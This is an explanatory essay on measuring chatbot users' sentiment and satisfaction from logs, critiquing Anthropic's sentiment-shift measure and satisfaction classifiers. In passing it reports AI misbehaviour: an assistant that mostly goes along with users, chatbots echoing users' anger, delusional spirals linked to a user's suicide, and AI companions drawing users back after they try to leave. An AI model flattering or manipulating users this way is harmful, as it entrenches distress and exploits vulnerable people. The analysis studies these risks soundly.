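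Machine labels may add little to an estimate once people have labeled enough conversations. Lee and colleagues tested seven automated judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. None was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than an average of the same number of human labels. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

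*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when researchers skip these steps. It repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real effect. By choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could produce a statistically significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. The risk of a wrong conclusion was no lower on tasks where human labellers agreed more.

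Baumann and colleagues found false effects about 10% of the time when they used 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 40% when they added machine labels without correction. The correction methods also controlled false effects, but they raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Errors were most common for results near the threshold of statistical significance, so small average changes in users' tone call for particular caution.

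All these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. If the labels come from outside readers, the corrected figure estimates what those readers would have said about every conversation, and it reproduces their errors, such as emotions they would have missed. A company could instead ask a random sample of users how they felt that evening and use their answers as the labels. The same arithmetic would then estimate how all users felt, as long as those who answered resembled those who didn't. It would not estimate benefit, because the company still wouldn't know how users would have fared without the conversation.

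## Sentiment change from the start to the end of a conversation

Anthropic's June 2025 study of support, advice and companionship, by Miles McCain and colleagues, measured whether people who brought a personal problem to Claude sounded better or worse by the end of the conversation. Claude pushed back on users in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, and the researchers were concerned that an assistant that mostly goes along with people might create a feedback loop that deepens or entrenches a bleak outlook.

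### How the measure works

The researchers started with 4,459,238 conversations, drawn at random from Claude's free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025. Claude removed conversations aimed at producing content, such as a cover letter or a short story, then selected those it classified as affective, in which people wanted coaching, counselling, companionship, relationship advice, or romantic or sexual roleplay. That left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. Roleplay was too rare to analyse, so the sentiment results cover only the other four types.

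Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, rated the users' wording as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. The researchers mapped these ratings onto a scale from −1 to +1, in steps of 0.5, and calculated:

sentiment shift = sentiment of last three user messages − sentiment of first three user messages

They included only conversations with at least six user messages, so the two sets of three never overlap.

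Under the prompt, the model should judge only how users express themselves and ignore the subject. Positive signs include joy, relief and peace, and negative signs include crying, anger and frustration. If neither kind is clear, the model should answer "neutral". The prompt gives the example of a person who feels "such peace thinking about death", which the model should rate as positive. This rule sensibly keeps a calm conversation about a bereavement from counting as distress just because someone has died. But it would also give a positive shift to a conversation in which a suicidal person's wording grew calmer.

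### Scoring one conversation

Karin's exchange about Paul had only four messages from her, so the study would have left it out. Suppose she had written seven.

| Karin's message | Likely rating | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "I'm furious. Paul blamed me in front of the whole team." | Very negative | −1 |
| 2. "It was humiliating and I keep going over it." | Negative | −0.5 |
| 3. "I want to send him a message tonight." | Neutral | 0 |
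| 4. "I feel sick about seeing him tomorrow." | Negative | Not used |
| 5. "Can you make it shorter?" | Neutral | 0 |
| 6. "Take out the second sentence." | Neutral | 0 |
| 7. "Thanks, that's great." | Positive | 0.5 |

If the model rates each message separately and the researchers average the scores, Karin's score rises from (−1 − 0.5 + 0) / 3 = −0.5 at the start to (0 + 0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.17 at the end, a shift of +0.67.

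Anthropic's appendix doesn't make clear whether the researchers did this or gave the model each set of three messages as one passage, which would get a single rating. The model might then rate Karin's first passage negative or very negative and her last one neutral or positive, so her shift could be +0.5, +1 or +1.5.

With separate ratings, three-quarters of Karin's shift comes from her anger disappearing once she starts editing, and the rest comes from her thanks. Anthropic mentions in a footnote that people may describe a problem negatively at first and discuss it more neutrally later. Karin's dread of the next morning doesn't affect her score because it appears in the middle of the conversation. In a conversation with 50 user messages, 44 would not affect the score.

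### What the study found

On average, conversations ended slightly more positively than they began. The researchers also looked at the whole distribution, because the same average could result from one group improving a great deal and another getting much worse. The distribution had a single peak near zero and leaned slightly positive. No change was the most common outcome, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

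Anthropic concluded that Claude generally avoids reinforcing negative emotional patterns, and called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. It did not claim to know how users felt or whether the change in sentiment lasted. It could not study dependence because it had not followed people across conversations, and it left delusions and extreme use for separate research.

The result is good evidence that people don't commonly sound worse and worse as they talk to Claude. It is weaker evidence against entrenchment, because a shift of zero can mean that a user was neutral throughout or that they were very negative at both the start and the end. The measure also can't show decline in the most upset users, who start at the bottom of the scale. Reporting results separately by starting score would help, although extreme scores tend to move back towards the middle whatever the assistant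 does.

A small number of spirals could also go unnoticed. If one conversation in 200 went badly wrong, a sample of 50,000 would contain 250 of them, probably too few to produce a second peak.

Some harmful conversations might score as improvements. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people reportedly harmed psychologically by using chatbots. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages expressing romantic interest. One user, who died by suicide while messaging the chatbot, had told it they were in love with it. Anthropic's prompt would probably lead a model to rate such a declaration as positive. Many participants came from a support group, so the study can't show how common these cases are.

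### What the benchmark scores prove

Anthropic tested its sentiment classifier on 1,000 examples from each of three public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Positive, negative | 92.4% |
| SST-2, excerpts from film reviews | Positive, negative | 84.1% |
| TweetEval, tweets | Positive, neutral, negative | 67.6% |

The two film benchmarks have no neutral category, so the researchers counted the classifier's "neutral" answers as positive. Confusing neutral with positive therefore could not lower its score, but it does change a measure of sentiment shift. Only the tweet benchmark tests for this confusion, and the classifier was wrong on about a third of the tweets. Tweets are hard for other systems too, since the best published result that Anthropic cites is 73.4%.

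None of the three tests checks whether the model can distinguish "negative" from "very negative". That distinction matters for distressed users, whose wording may become much more negative, or somewhat less negative, without ever becoming neutral.

Distressed people may also express themselves less directly than film reviewers. Someone who writes "I don't see much point any more" mentions no crying, anger or pain, so a model following its instructions might label the message "neutral". Pasted text could instead make the score too negative. Nam and colleagues noticed that their classifier often labelled pasted error messages as negative, so they had a model separate out the developer's own words and scored those again. Similarly, a user discussing a break-up might paste a cruel message from the other person. Anthropic ignored attached files but does not describe any step for handling pasted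 text.

Anthropic compared its classifiers with human labels for conversation type, content creation and pushback, but not for sentiment. Staff reviewed the sentiment classifier's disagreements with the benchmarks and judged it suitable for tracking shifts within conversations. However, no benchmark tested it on a shift or on a conversation of any length.

*AttuneBench* had only 11 participants, but its data would allow a better test. The participants reported their mood before and after each of 200 conversations with language models, using a standard questionnaire with 20 emotion words. Researchers could compare the sentiment shift in each conversation with the change in reported mood. *AttuneBench* itself asked 11 models to predict which emotions participants had tagged during the conversation. The best model scored 0.14, where 1 is a perfect match, or 0.28 with partial credit for similar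 emotions. Choosing among 20 emotions is much harder than telling positive from negative, so these low scores don't show that a sentiment classifier would fail.

### How errors combine

A shift contains the errors of two scores. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ, then

standard deviation of error in shift = √(σ² + σ²) ≈ 1.41σ

Subtracting the starting sentiment score from the ending score also removes some of the real differences between users. A person who writes expressively may do so at both the start and the end of a conversation, and the effect on the two scores then cancels out.

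For example, suppose that opening and closing scores each have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 is error, and that their correlation is 0.5. The variance of the shift is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1, and its error variance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Error therefore accounts for 20% of the variation in each score but 40% of the variation in the shift.

Ye and colleagues checked how well an automated scorer measured the change in sentiment in their mindfulness trial. Two people rated the first and last messages from 34 sessions, without knowing which came first. On the trial's scale of 0 to 10, the scorer differed from the average human rating by 0.97 points for single messages and 1.25 points for the change between them. It agreed with the raters about the direction of the change in 82.4% of sessions.

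Overall agreement was a little higher for shifts (0.87, where 1 is perfect) than for single messages (0.82), probably because tone changed a lot in that trial. Shifts in Claude conversations are mostly small, so errors of the same size would distort them more. An error of 1.25 points equals 0.25 on Anthropic's scale, which is enough to make a small fall look like a rise.

Random errors mostly cancel out in an average over thousands of conversations, so they can't explain Anthropic's positive result. Systematic errors cancel only if they are the same at the start and end of a conversation. Suppose the model rates one in ten opening messages a step (0.5) too low because people describe upsetting events in them, but doesn't make this mistake with closing messages. If the researchers calculate the shift from separate ratings of the opening and closing messages, the average shift will be 0.1 ×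 0.5 = 0.05 too high. A larger sample would not remove this error, and Anthropic's error bars would not include it, because they reflect only chance differences in which conversations were sampled.

The instruction to answer "neutral" when there are no clear signs may also pull both scores towards zero. If so, part of the narrow peak in Anthropic's distribution comes from the classifier rather than from stable emotions.

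### Emotional trajectories in other logs

Anthropic's 2026 study of personal guidance graded Claude's replies for excessive agreement and praise but did not report changes in users' tone. Other researchers have tracked tone in chatbot logs, but they used different scales and compared different parts of the conversation. Their results can be compared with Anthropic's only in direction and general shape.

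*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) studied an Infermedica chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends a level of care. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled users' attitude to the chatbot in 16,316 conversations, once from the first three exchanges and once from the whole conversation. Positive labels rose from 1.3% to 18.7%, and negative labels from 1.7% to 7.7%. If positive counts as 1 and negative as −1, the average rises by only 0.11, which looks like a mild improvement even though the share of negative users more than quadrupled.

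The positive figure is probably too high because the prompt counted follow-up questions as a sign of a positive attitude. The researchers also did not formally check the labels against human ones, and they excluded the 46% of conversations that users abandoned. Anthropic's six-message minimum similarly excludes anyone who leaves annoyed after two messages.

In other settings, tone drifts towards neutral. *Comparative Analysis of Human vs. AI-powered Support in VRChat Communities on Discord* (2026) examined support channels for VRChat, a virtual-reality platform. Conversations with an AI helper tended to end near neutral (2 on the study's scale), even when they began negatively, while conversations with human helpers ended at around 1.5. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) followed exchanges with Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Many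 users who had posted something negative sounded more neutral or positive after its reply, but some who had posted something positive became angry or frustrated.

A move from negative to neutral sentiment may mean only that people are expressing less emotion of any kind. *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia’s Online Chat Service* counted emotional words in crisis chats with human helpers. Words for negative emotion and suffering became less common by the end of the chats, and words for positive emotion also declined, but by less. A single scale from negative to positive could show this as an improvement and hide the decline in positive words, which separate counts reveal.

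When people want a task done, their later messages are often complaints. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that later messages in WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection of conversations, often contained negative feedback and seldom contained positive feedback. In the Google logs, Nam and colleagues rated about 7% of developers' messages as negative and 1% as positive. Negative conversations lasted about ten turns, positive ones six and neutral ones four, perhaps because developers stopped once they got a working answer.

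*AI-Enabled, Text-Based Health Coaching and Navigation for Employees to Support Health Outcomes* found the opposite association with length on a service where people text with a coach. Tone improved in 57% of 1,540 conversations, and longer conversations were more likely to improve, either because talking helped or because people who felt better kept talking. Requiring a minimum conversation length may therefore select frustrated users on one service and contented users on another.

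*Use of Digital Peer Support for Employee Well-Being* analysed moderated group support chats between people and found improvement in all eight feelings it measured, including loneliness, stress and optimism. A more positive tone by the end of Claude conversations might reflect a general effect of talking about a problem, or people's politeness when ending conversations, rather than anything particular to Claude.

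Few of these studies examine how the chatbot's tone and the user's tone influence each other, which is how a spiral would develop. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, using more than 30,000 screenshots that users had posted on Reddit of their conversations with AI companions. The emotions in a chatbot's reply tended to follow those in the user's preceding message, strongly for joy and more weakly for anger. After a user's first burst of strong anger, the chatbot's reply was angrier than its average.

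This is evidence that chatbots echo users, but not that the echo makes users angrier, so it supports only half of a feedback loop. The screenshots averaged only about five turns, and people tend to post the most striking exchanges. Testing for the full loop would require longer conversations with every turn in order, including the middle messages that Anthropic's measure leaves out.

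## Thanks, politeness and the way conversations end

Anthropic found that people tend to sound slightly more positive by the end of a conversation with Claude. It is tempting to infer that the conversations helped them, though Anthropic does not go that far. The inference depends on four premises:

1. The conversations that researchers score are similar to those they leave out.
2. The rise in tone is more than the usual course of a conversation that starts with a problem and ends with a goodbye.
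3. People who write more positively also feel better.
4. The conversation caused the improvement and left the user better off.

The last premise concerns the counterfactual, which logs don't record. Researchers can test the other three, at least in part.

### How people bring a conversation to a close

A conversation has no natural stopping point. Schegloff and Sacks, in *Opening up Closings*, a 1973 study of recorded everyday talk, start from the rule that whenever one speaker finishes, another may begin. So if someone just stops talking, they seem to be choosing not to reply, and the other person may think they are angry or brusque.

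People avoid this by closing in steps. One speaker says something like "well" or "OK" to show that they have nothing more to say and to let the other raise a new subject. If the other person has nothing to add, they exchange a final pair of phrases, such as "bye" and "bye" or "thank you" and "you're welcome", and both can stop without giving offence. Thanks can also come slightly earlier, as a sign of what kind of conversation it was.

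People say thanks in this way even when the news is bad. In one of the transcripts, a caller learns that something will probably cost about 25 dollars, says "Oh boy" with a laugh, and then says "Okay, thank you". Schegloff and Sacks argue that nobody can tell what purpose such a phrase serves by examining it alone. In another call, a man tells a friend who is going out to dinner to get dressed and collect some free food. He phrases it as a command, but both treat it as the start of their goodbyes. A classifier that rates each message separately would miss this context.

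Some people are polite to chatbots even though they could close the window without offending anyone. *Everything Counts* (2025) describes two people, Tom and Ana, saying goodbye to a talking robot. Tom wishes it a good day and, when it asks whether he has to leave, apologises and says he must go. Ana murmurs that it is not very intelligent. From a log of Tom's words alone, the visit would seem pleasant. In *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, Gooding and Grefenstette (2025) describe an assistant that repeatedly fails to work out which television episode a user is watching. The user complains that it is slow and changes the subject, but ends the conversation with "Thanks for talking to me."

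### How often people say thanks

People thank each other less often than English speakers might expect. *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) reports on 928 granted requests in recordings of informal daily life in eight languages. The person who had asked expressed gratitude after only 5.5% of them, even counting nods and words such as "sweet". English speakers did so 14.5% of the time. Speakers of Cha'palaa, a language of Ecuador with no conventional phrase for "thank you", never did so in 96 cases. The researchers conclude that feeling gratitude and voicing it are separate. They excluded shops and other service encounters, where thanks seems to be more common and which may be more like a chat with an assistant.

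KnowTechie reports a 2025 YouGov survey in which 43% of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries said they regularly say "please" or "thank you" to AI. In TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, 71% of British users said they were always polite. The polite users' reasons were unrelated to having received help. Most said it was nice to be polite, and the rest wanted to protect themselves in case of an AI uprising.

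Logs show much less courtesy than the surveys do. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) used a classifier to label users' manners in 250,000 conversations. It labeled 81.5% blunt, meaning the user made terse requests and did not acknowledge the AI's answers. Only 5.6% were labeled polite, a category that includes saying thank you, and 0.4% deferential. The surveys and the logs cover different people, and someone who regularly thanks an assistant may still not do so in most conversations.

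Users' politeness also varies for reasons unrelated to how much the assistant helps them. Kilian (2026), in *Full Paper at CHIIR 2026*, describes a study of 30 conversations about cooking in which users fell into four groups, from "hyperpolite" to "hyperefficient". *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) cites a small experiment in which people were politer to ChatGPT when they spoke than when they typed. A company that added a voice to its assistant might therefore receive more thanks without helping anyone more. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) suggests that people have changed how they address chatbots as they have got used to them, so a decline in thanks from one year to the next need not mean that the answers got worse.

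*No Universal Courtesy* cites an experiment with 1,684 people in which politeness faded during a session, and faded faster with an AI than with another person. This is evidence against the idea that users' tone gets warmer during a conversation because they are being polite. If the result is typical, fading politeness should make later messages sound slightly colder, though politeness could still return in the last message, when people say goodbye.

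### What thanks and planning add to the score

Suppose Karin comes back a week after the quarrel and writes six messages. A classifier rates each message separately on Anthropic's scale from −1 to +1.

| Karin's message | Score |
|---|---|
| 1. "Paul ignored me in the meeting again." | −0.5 |
| 2. "It's getting me down." | −0.5 |
| 3. "Should I talk to our manager?" | 0 |
| 4. "What would I say to her?" | 0 |
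| 5. "Make it two sentences." | 0 |
| 6. "Perfect, thank you." | +0.5 |

Karin's first three messages have an average sentiment of −0.33 and her last three +0.17, a shift of +0.5. Without her closing thanks, the other two average 0 and the shift falls to +0.33, so one polite message accounts for a third of her improvement.

The rest may come only from the conversation moving from problem to plan, a possibility Anthropic raises in its footnote. Karin has to explain what is wrong before the assistant can advise her, and "make it two sentences" expresses no emotion, however she feels. Her score would be the same if the draft were bound to annoy her manager and she hadn't noticed.

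Users' habit of describing their problem first probably affects the average shift across many conversations more than their closing thanks do. A closing thanks that raises one message from neutral to positive adds 0.17 to a conversation's shift. If 6% of conversations ended that way, the average would rise by 0.01, and if 43% did, by 0.07. But if half of all users opened as Karin did, with two mildly negative messages, and then wrote only neutral ones, the average would rise by 0.17. People who discuss personal problems may thank an assistant more often than people who want a spreadsheet formula, so thanks could add well over 0.01 to the average.

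An assistant's own habits can raise the score. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (2017) studied a chat service staffed by human workers, who often asked users whether they needed anything else, sometimes more than once. One user who had already thanked them answered "Nope. Thanks a lot". If the assistant asked Karin the same question and she gave the same answer, her last three messages would score 0, +0.5 and +0.5, and her shift would rise from +0.5 to +0.67. The question can also backfire. Another user of the service wanted to know why the workers kept asking it.

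### Users who leave without a word

Anthropic's six-message minimum excludes people who give up early. Someone who gives up after ten messages is included, but their last message may be another request that gives no sign they were about to quit.

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 378 programming conversations from public collections. Some users reworded a request after a poor answer, got another poor answer, and abruptly ended the conversation. The researchers acknowledge that their satisfaction scores could miss people who abandon a conversation, because the scores rely on responses and explicit feedback.

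A small group of missing users can change the average considerably. Suppose 900 of 1,000 conversations have an average shift of +0.1, and the other 100 would have averaged −0.5 if the users had stayed to say what they thought. The average for all 1,000 would be +0.04, but researchers who see only the 900 would report +0.1.

The number of messages can depend on how well an assistant works. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) ran trials of a coding agent that randomly assigned conversations to different models. Users rated the GPT-5 version lower than the Claude Sonnet 4 version. In rated sessions, they sent an average of 13.5 messages with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Claude Sonnet 4. They pushed code (uploaded it to a shared project) in 45% of the rated GPT-5 sessions and 61% of the Claude Sonnet 4 ones. The researchers think users of the GPT-5 version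 gave up earlier. If so, excluding conversations below a minimum length would remove more of that version's failures and make it look better than it was.

Silence can also mean that someone got what they needed and left, so the missing conversations include successes, and nobody can tell from the remaining ones whether the average is too high or too low. Somewhat reassuringly, Chen and colleagues found that users who didn't give ratings wrote fewer messages than those who did, but their sessions showed similar signs of frustration and of mistakes by the agent.

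### Thanks as evidence of satisfaction

Some measures of satisfaction count gratitude by design. In one prompt, Chen and colleagues asked language models to rate users' satisfaction and to consider whether the user "expressed gratitude or frustration" and whether the conversation ended on a positive note. Zhang and colleagues treated thanks in a user's next message as a sign of satisfaction with the previous answer. Such scores can't independently confirm an improvement in users' tone, because the same "thank you" may raise both measures.

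A defender of these measures can reply that thanks is often sincere, since nobody has to thank a machine. The study of closings gives this some support. Schegloff and Sacks note that when a conversation is about a single matter and the person who raised it moves to end the conversation, this may show that they consider the matter settled. Karin's "perfect" is also a comment on the draft, unlike a plain "bye".

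The emotional tone of users' messages gives some indication of their satisfaction. In the coding trials, tone and whether the user pushed code were the two most useful clues to the user's star rating. The researchers also read 20 sessions with low ratings and found that users' irritation often followed real failures, such as missing software or tests that kept failing. Even so, the best model, which combined 15 clues, had a correlation of only 0.29 with the ratings. Gooding and Grefenstette had a language model score whole transcripts. In 70% of pairs of conversations with different ratings, it gave the higher score to the one the user preferred, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Neither study measured how much users' thanks contributed to these results.

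Thanks can soften a complaint. One user quoted in *How To Do Things With Prompts* writes "Great work thank you, great length!" and then tells the chatbot to stop moving on to future topics. The user seems pleased with the length but not with the jump ahead, so a single positive label would hide the correction.

A pleasant goodbye may raise even users' own ratings of a conversation. *Tartan* (2018) describes a chatbot built for a competition on Amazon's Alexa. In some conversations, Amazon's software cut the chatbot off when it detected that the user wanted to stop. Others ended with the chatbot's own goodbye and a few pleasantries, and users rated these 11% higher. The team saw no other difference between the two groups and doubted that the goodbye had made the conversation itself better. But users were not randomly assigned to an ending, and the abrupt cut-off may have annoyed some of them.

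In the same competition, users whom the chatbot classed as being in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 5, than those it classed as unhappy. Thanks and high ratings could therefore be linked partly because cheerful people give more of both.

### Whether wording follows mood

Even if researchers could remove every courtesy and correct for the users who left, they would still need to know whether people who write more positively feel better. Most of the evidence on this question comes from social media, where researchers can compare what people post with how they say they feel.

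In *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window Into People's Subjective Experience of Emotion?*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) found that counts of positive and negative words in Facebook posts did not track how users said they felt, but ratings by human judges who read the posts did. A language model can take context into account, as the judges did, so it may do better than a word count. It will still miss a good deal, as did the models that Li, Zhou and colleagues tested.

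A few common words can distort a text-based measure, even one that covers a whole country. *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared about 1.5 billion tweets with telephone surveys of well-being in 1,208 US counties. Word counts gave inconsistent results because people in different places use the same words differently. Removing three of the most frequent words improved the estimates noticeably. "Thanks" could cause a similar problem in chat logs because it is common and some groups use it far more than others.

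The average tone of text from a large group can track the group's mood well. *Validating daily social media macroscopes of emotions* found strong correlations between the daily tone of discussions on a newspaper's website and the mood its readers reported. This is good evidence that tone contains information about mood, but it does not validate comparing the start of a conversation with its end. If every reader had ended each comment with a cheerful phrase, the daily correlation would have been just as strong. In a chat, the same habit would raise the closing score without changing the opening score.

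The small mindfulness trial by Ye and colleagues is closer to the case of chatbots, and there tone and reported mood came apart.

### Tests that could separate help from manners

The simplest test is to remove closing messages and score the conversations again. If most of the rise disappears, most of it came from goodbyes. Anthropic does not report doing this. Deleting only the last message would not be enough, since users may say goodbye and then carry on. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) searched whole conversations for farewells because a chatbot may draw users back in after they try to leave. The test should also keep comments such as "that fixed it", which give information about the result.

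Removing closings would not correct for the tendency of users to describe their problem first. To do that, researchers could compare how users describe the problem at the start and at the end, ignoring requests such as "make it shorter". If Karin's last remark about Paul was as bitter as her first, her score would stay the same. Many users never mention the problem again, so this test would work only for some conversations. Researchers could also ask people to write about a problem and then plan what to do, all without an assistant. The change in their tone would show how much improvement to expect from the order of topics alone.

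To test whether users' tone depends on how much they were helped, researchers could give some volunteers correct advice and others plausible but faulty advice on a harmless task, then compare how they end their conversations. If both groups sound equally pleased, a positive ending is weak evidence that the advice was good. Naveed and Fain took a step toward this test in their experiment with four versions of a model, but they did not plant errors or examine how people ended their conversations.

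A comparison across languages could show how much of the rise depends on local manners. If users' thanks cause the rise, the rise should be larger among English speakers than among Lao speakers, who seldom thank each other in daily life. Floyd and colleagues compared languages this way in conversations between people, but not with chatbots. Researchers making this comparison with chatbots would have to allow for the classifier's uneven accuracy across languages.

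A company could test its assistant's influence on closings more directly by having it ask "Anything else?" in a random half of conversations. The question comes after the advice, so any immediate difference in tone between the two groups would show how much manners alone can raise the score.

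## Estimating satisfaction from what users write

User satisfaction estimation means trying to predict how a user would rate an exchange from signs in what they write. These signs include thanking the assistant, asking follow-up questions, accepting suggestions, complaining, and repeating a request that the assistant misunderstood.

As early as 1997, the PARADISE framework estimated users' satisfaction with spoken systems from human notes on whether the task succeeded and how much effort the dialogue took. Later, Amazon's Alexa sometimes asked users, "Did I answer your question?" According to *Large scale hybrid approach for predicting user satisfaction with conversational agents*, asking too often would annoy people, so Amazon limited the requests and trained a model to predict the missing answers.

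Academic researchers have mostly worked with conversations in which people book hotels or look for films. In 2021, Sun and colleagues had people rate user satisfaction in several such collections on a scale from 1 to 5, and researchers have since used these ratings to compare many methods. But the raters were judging how someone else felt about the exchange. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) makes this explicit by asking its judges to imagine that they are the user. A classifier that matches such ratings predicts an observer's judgment of the user's satisfaction.

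### Learning a rubric from users' ratings

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot had given their own conversations. Their method, SPUR, has GPT-4 write a marking scheme, or rubric, and then apply it:

1. GPT-4 reads conversations that users liked and lists up to three ways in which each user showed satisfaction. It does the same for dissatisfaction in conversations that users disliked.
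2. GPT-4 condenses the lists into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. It works through the lists in batches, updating the rubric each time, because they are too long for one prompt.
3. For a new conversation, GPT-4 decides whether each sign is present. If it is, GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10 how much it probably affected the user's satisfaction. If not, the sign scores 0.

The overall score is

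satisfaction score = sum of scores for signs of satisfaction − sum of scores for signs of dissatisfaction

and can range from −100 to 100.

The Copilot rubric counts gratitude, praise and follow-up questions as signs of satisfaction, and repetition, errors and a sudden end as signs of dissatisfaction. GPT-4 might give Karin's first conversation 8 for gratitude, 7 for praise and, because she asked for a second draft, 3 for repetition, which would make her score 8 + 7 − 3 = 12. Because the rubric is readable, an analyst can see that all the positive points came from one short closing message, which may partly reflect politeness.

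Lin and colleagues compared SPUR to GPT-4 without a rubric and to older methods that train a smaller model on embeddings of the text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, here out of 100.

| Collection | SPUR | GPT-4 without a rubric | Best embedding method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 75.4 | 68.3 | 73.3 |
| MultiWOZ (bookings and information) | 59.0 | 53.6 | 52.5 |
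| SGD (bookings and information) | 72.6 | 71.9 | 66.3 |
| ReDial (film recommendations) | 66.3 | 57.0 | 58.3 |

On Copilot, where users gave the verdicts, SPUR beat a simple embedding method by only about two points. These results are for small training sets, about 400 conversations for Copilot. With more training data, combining rubric scores with embeddings did better than SPUR alone.

The researchers also tried a preference model, which is normally used to train assistants and predicts which answers people prefer. It scored only 52.7 on Copilot. They attribute the low score to the model being trained on other people's judgements rather than the user's own.

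A rubric learned on one service may not suit another. Replacing the Copilot rubric with one learned from the collection being tested raised F1 by 13% on average, because users of a booking service show satisfaction in ways that Copilot users don't, such as confirming a booking. Researchers have nevertheless begun to treat the score as a general measure of user experience. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses it to study mismatches in expertise between users and an assistant, and cites the original paper for the score's validation.

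SPUR is expensive because GPT-4 has to process every conversation. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper method, PRAISE, which uses a language model only during training. The model proposes criteria such as "User thanks for solving problem quickly" and writes examples of what a user might say in each case. PRAISE then measures how closely real messages resemble the examples, and a simple statistical model turns the similarities into a label of satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. PRAISE keeps the criteria that improve its predictions.

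PRAISE labelled 60% to 66% of messages correctly on the three public collections. Always answering "satisfied" would have been right 40% to 50% of the time. PRAISE's F1 scores were between 57 and 64, compared with 32 to 42 for SPUR in the same tests. These SPUR scores are far below those that Lin and colleagues reported, but Kim and colleagues labelled single messages rather than whole conversations and added a neutral category that SPUR was not designed for.

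In one of their examples, a booking assistant reports that the user's dates are unavailable and offers to check others. The user declines and says thank you, and PRAISE wrongly predicts satisfaction, mainly because of the thanks.

### Testing classifiers on rewritten conversations

The public collections contain few clear complaints. Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *CAUSE*, counted 12,553 rated turns in MultiWOZ, of which 89% had the middle rating of 3 and only 6% had a 1 or 2. The share of low ratings depends on how researchers process them. Kim and colleagues averaged the ratings and counted anything below 3 as dissatisfied, which classified 27% of MultiWOZ messages as dissatisfied.

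Abolghasemi and colleagues counted ratings of 3 and above as satisfied, which made 811 of the 851 MultiWOZ test cases satisfied. A classifier that labeled every case satisfied would therefore be right 95% of the time.

To get more examples of dissatisfied users, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite the assistant's last reply so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the reverse. In Karin's case, GPT-4 might replace the shorter draft she asked for with a longer one and leave her messages unchanged. Two people judged each rewritten conversation, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers kept only the conversations in which the verdict had changed.

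When rewriting replies, GPT-4 turned satisfied cases into dissatisfied ones 65% of the time in MultiWOZ and 86% in SGD, but dissatisfied cases into satisfied ones only 48% and 15% of the time. Adding the successful rewrites raised the number of dissatisfied MultiWOZ test cases from 40 to 564, so a classifier that always answered "satisfied" would be right only 60% of the time. The best specialised models, trained on mostly satisfied conversations, also performed much worse as the share of dissatisfied cases grew. The performance of two small open language models given only a few examples fell less.

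These tests measure whether a classifier can identify a bad reply before the user reacts to it. The judges agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 and 0.86, but their instructions defined satisfaction as the system understanding the request and at least partly fulfilling it, which is closer to task success than to the user's own judgment. No user received the rewritten replies, so the test can't show how they would have affected users, although Abolghasemi and colleagues call the rewritten conversations "counterfactual".

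### The interaction-quality classifier for ChatGPT

The best-known estimate of satisfaction at scale comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. A four-country study from 2026 has the same title. The 2025 study used a random sample of messages sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. According to Solveo's summary, *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a classifier labeled interactions "good", "bad" or "unknown" based on the user's next message.

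Estimating satisfaction from a user's next message works well when that message is "thanks, that's great" or "no, that's wrong". Other messages are harder to interpret. If a user answers the first draft with "can you make it shorter?", they may be disappointed with it, or they may like it and want to polish it.

Good interactions became more common over the period, and by mid-2025 they outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was highest for self-expression, at about seven to one, and lowest for multimedia and technical help, at roughly two to one.

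The difference between uses could arise because poor emotional support is harder to detect than failed technical help, even if ChatGPT is no better at discussing feelings than at fixing computers. Someone whose code still fails can report an error message, but someone who gets poor emotional support may just say more about how they feel, which the classifier could label "unknown" or even "good".

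Users' explicit ratings provide some support for the classifier. According to a passage quoted in Doug Belshaw's *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?*, messages asking for information or advice scored higher in quality on both the classifier and direct user feedback. This agreement is useful evidence because the two measures come from different sources. But it only covers broad categories of message, and a classifier could rank those correctly while misjudging many individual answers.

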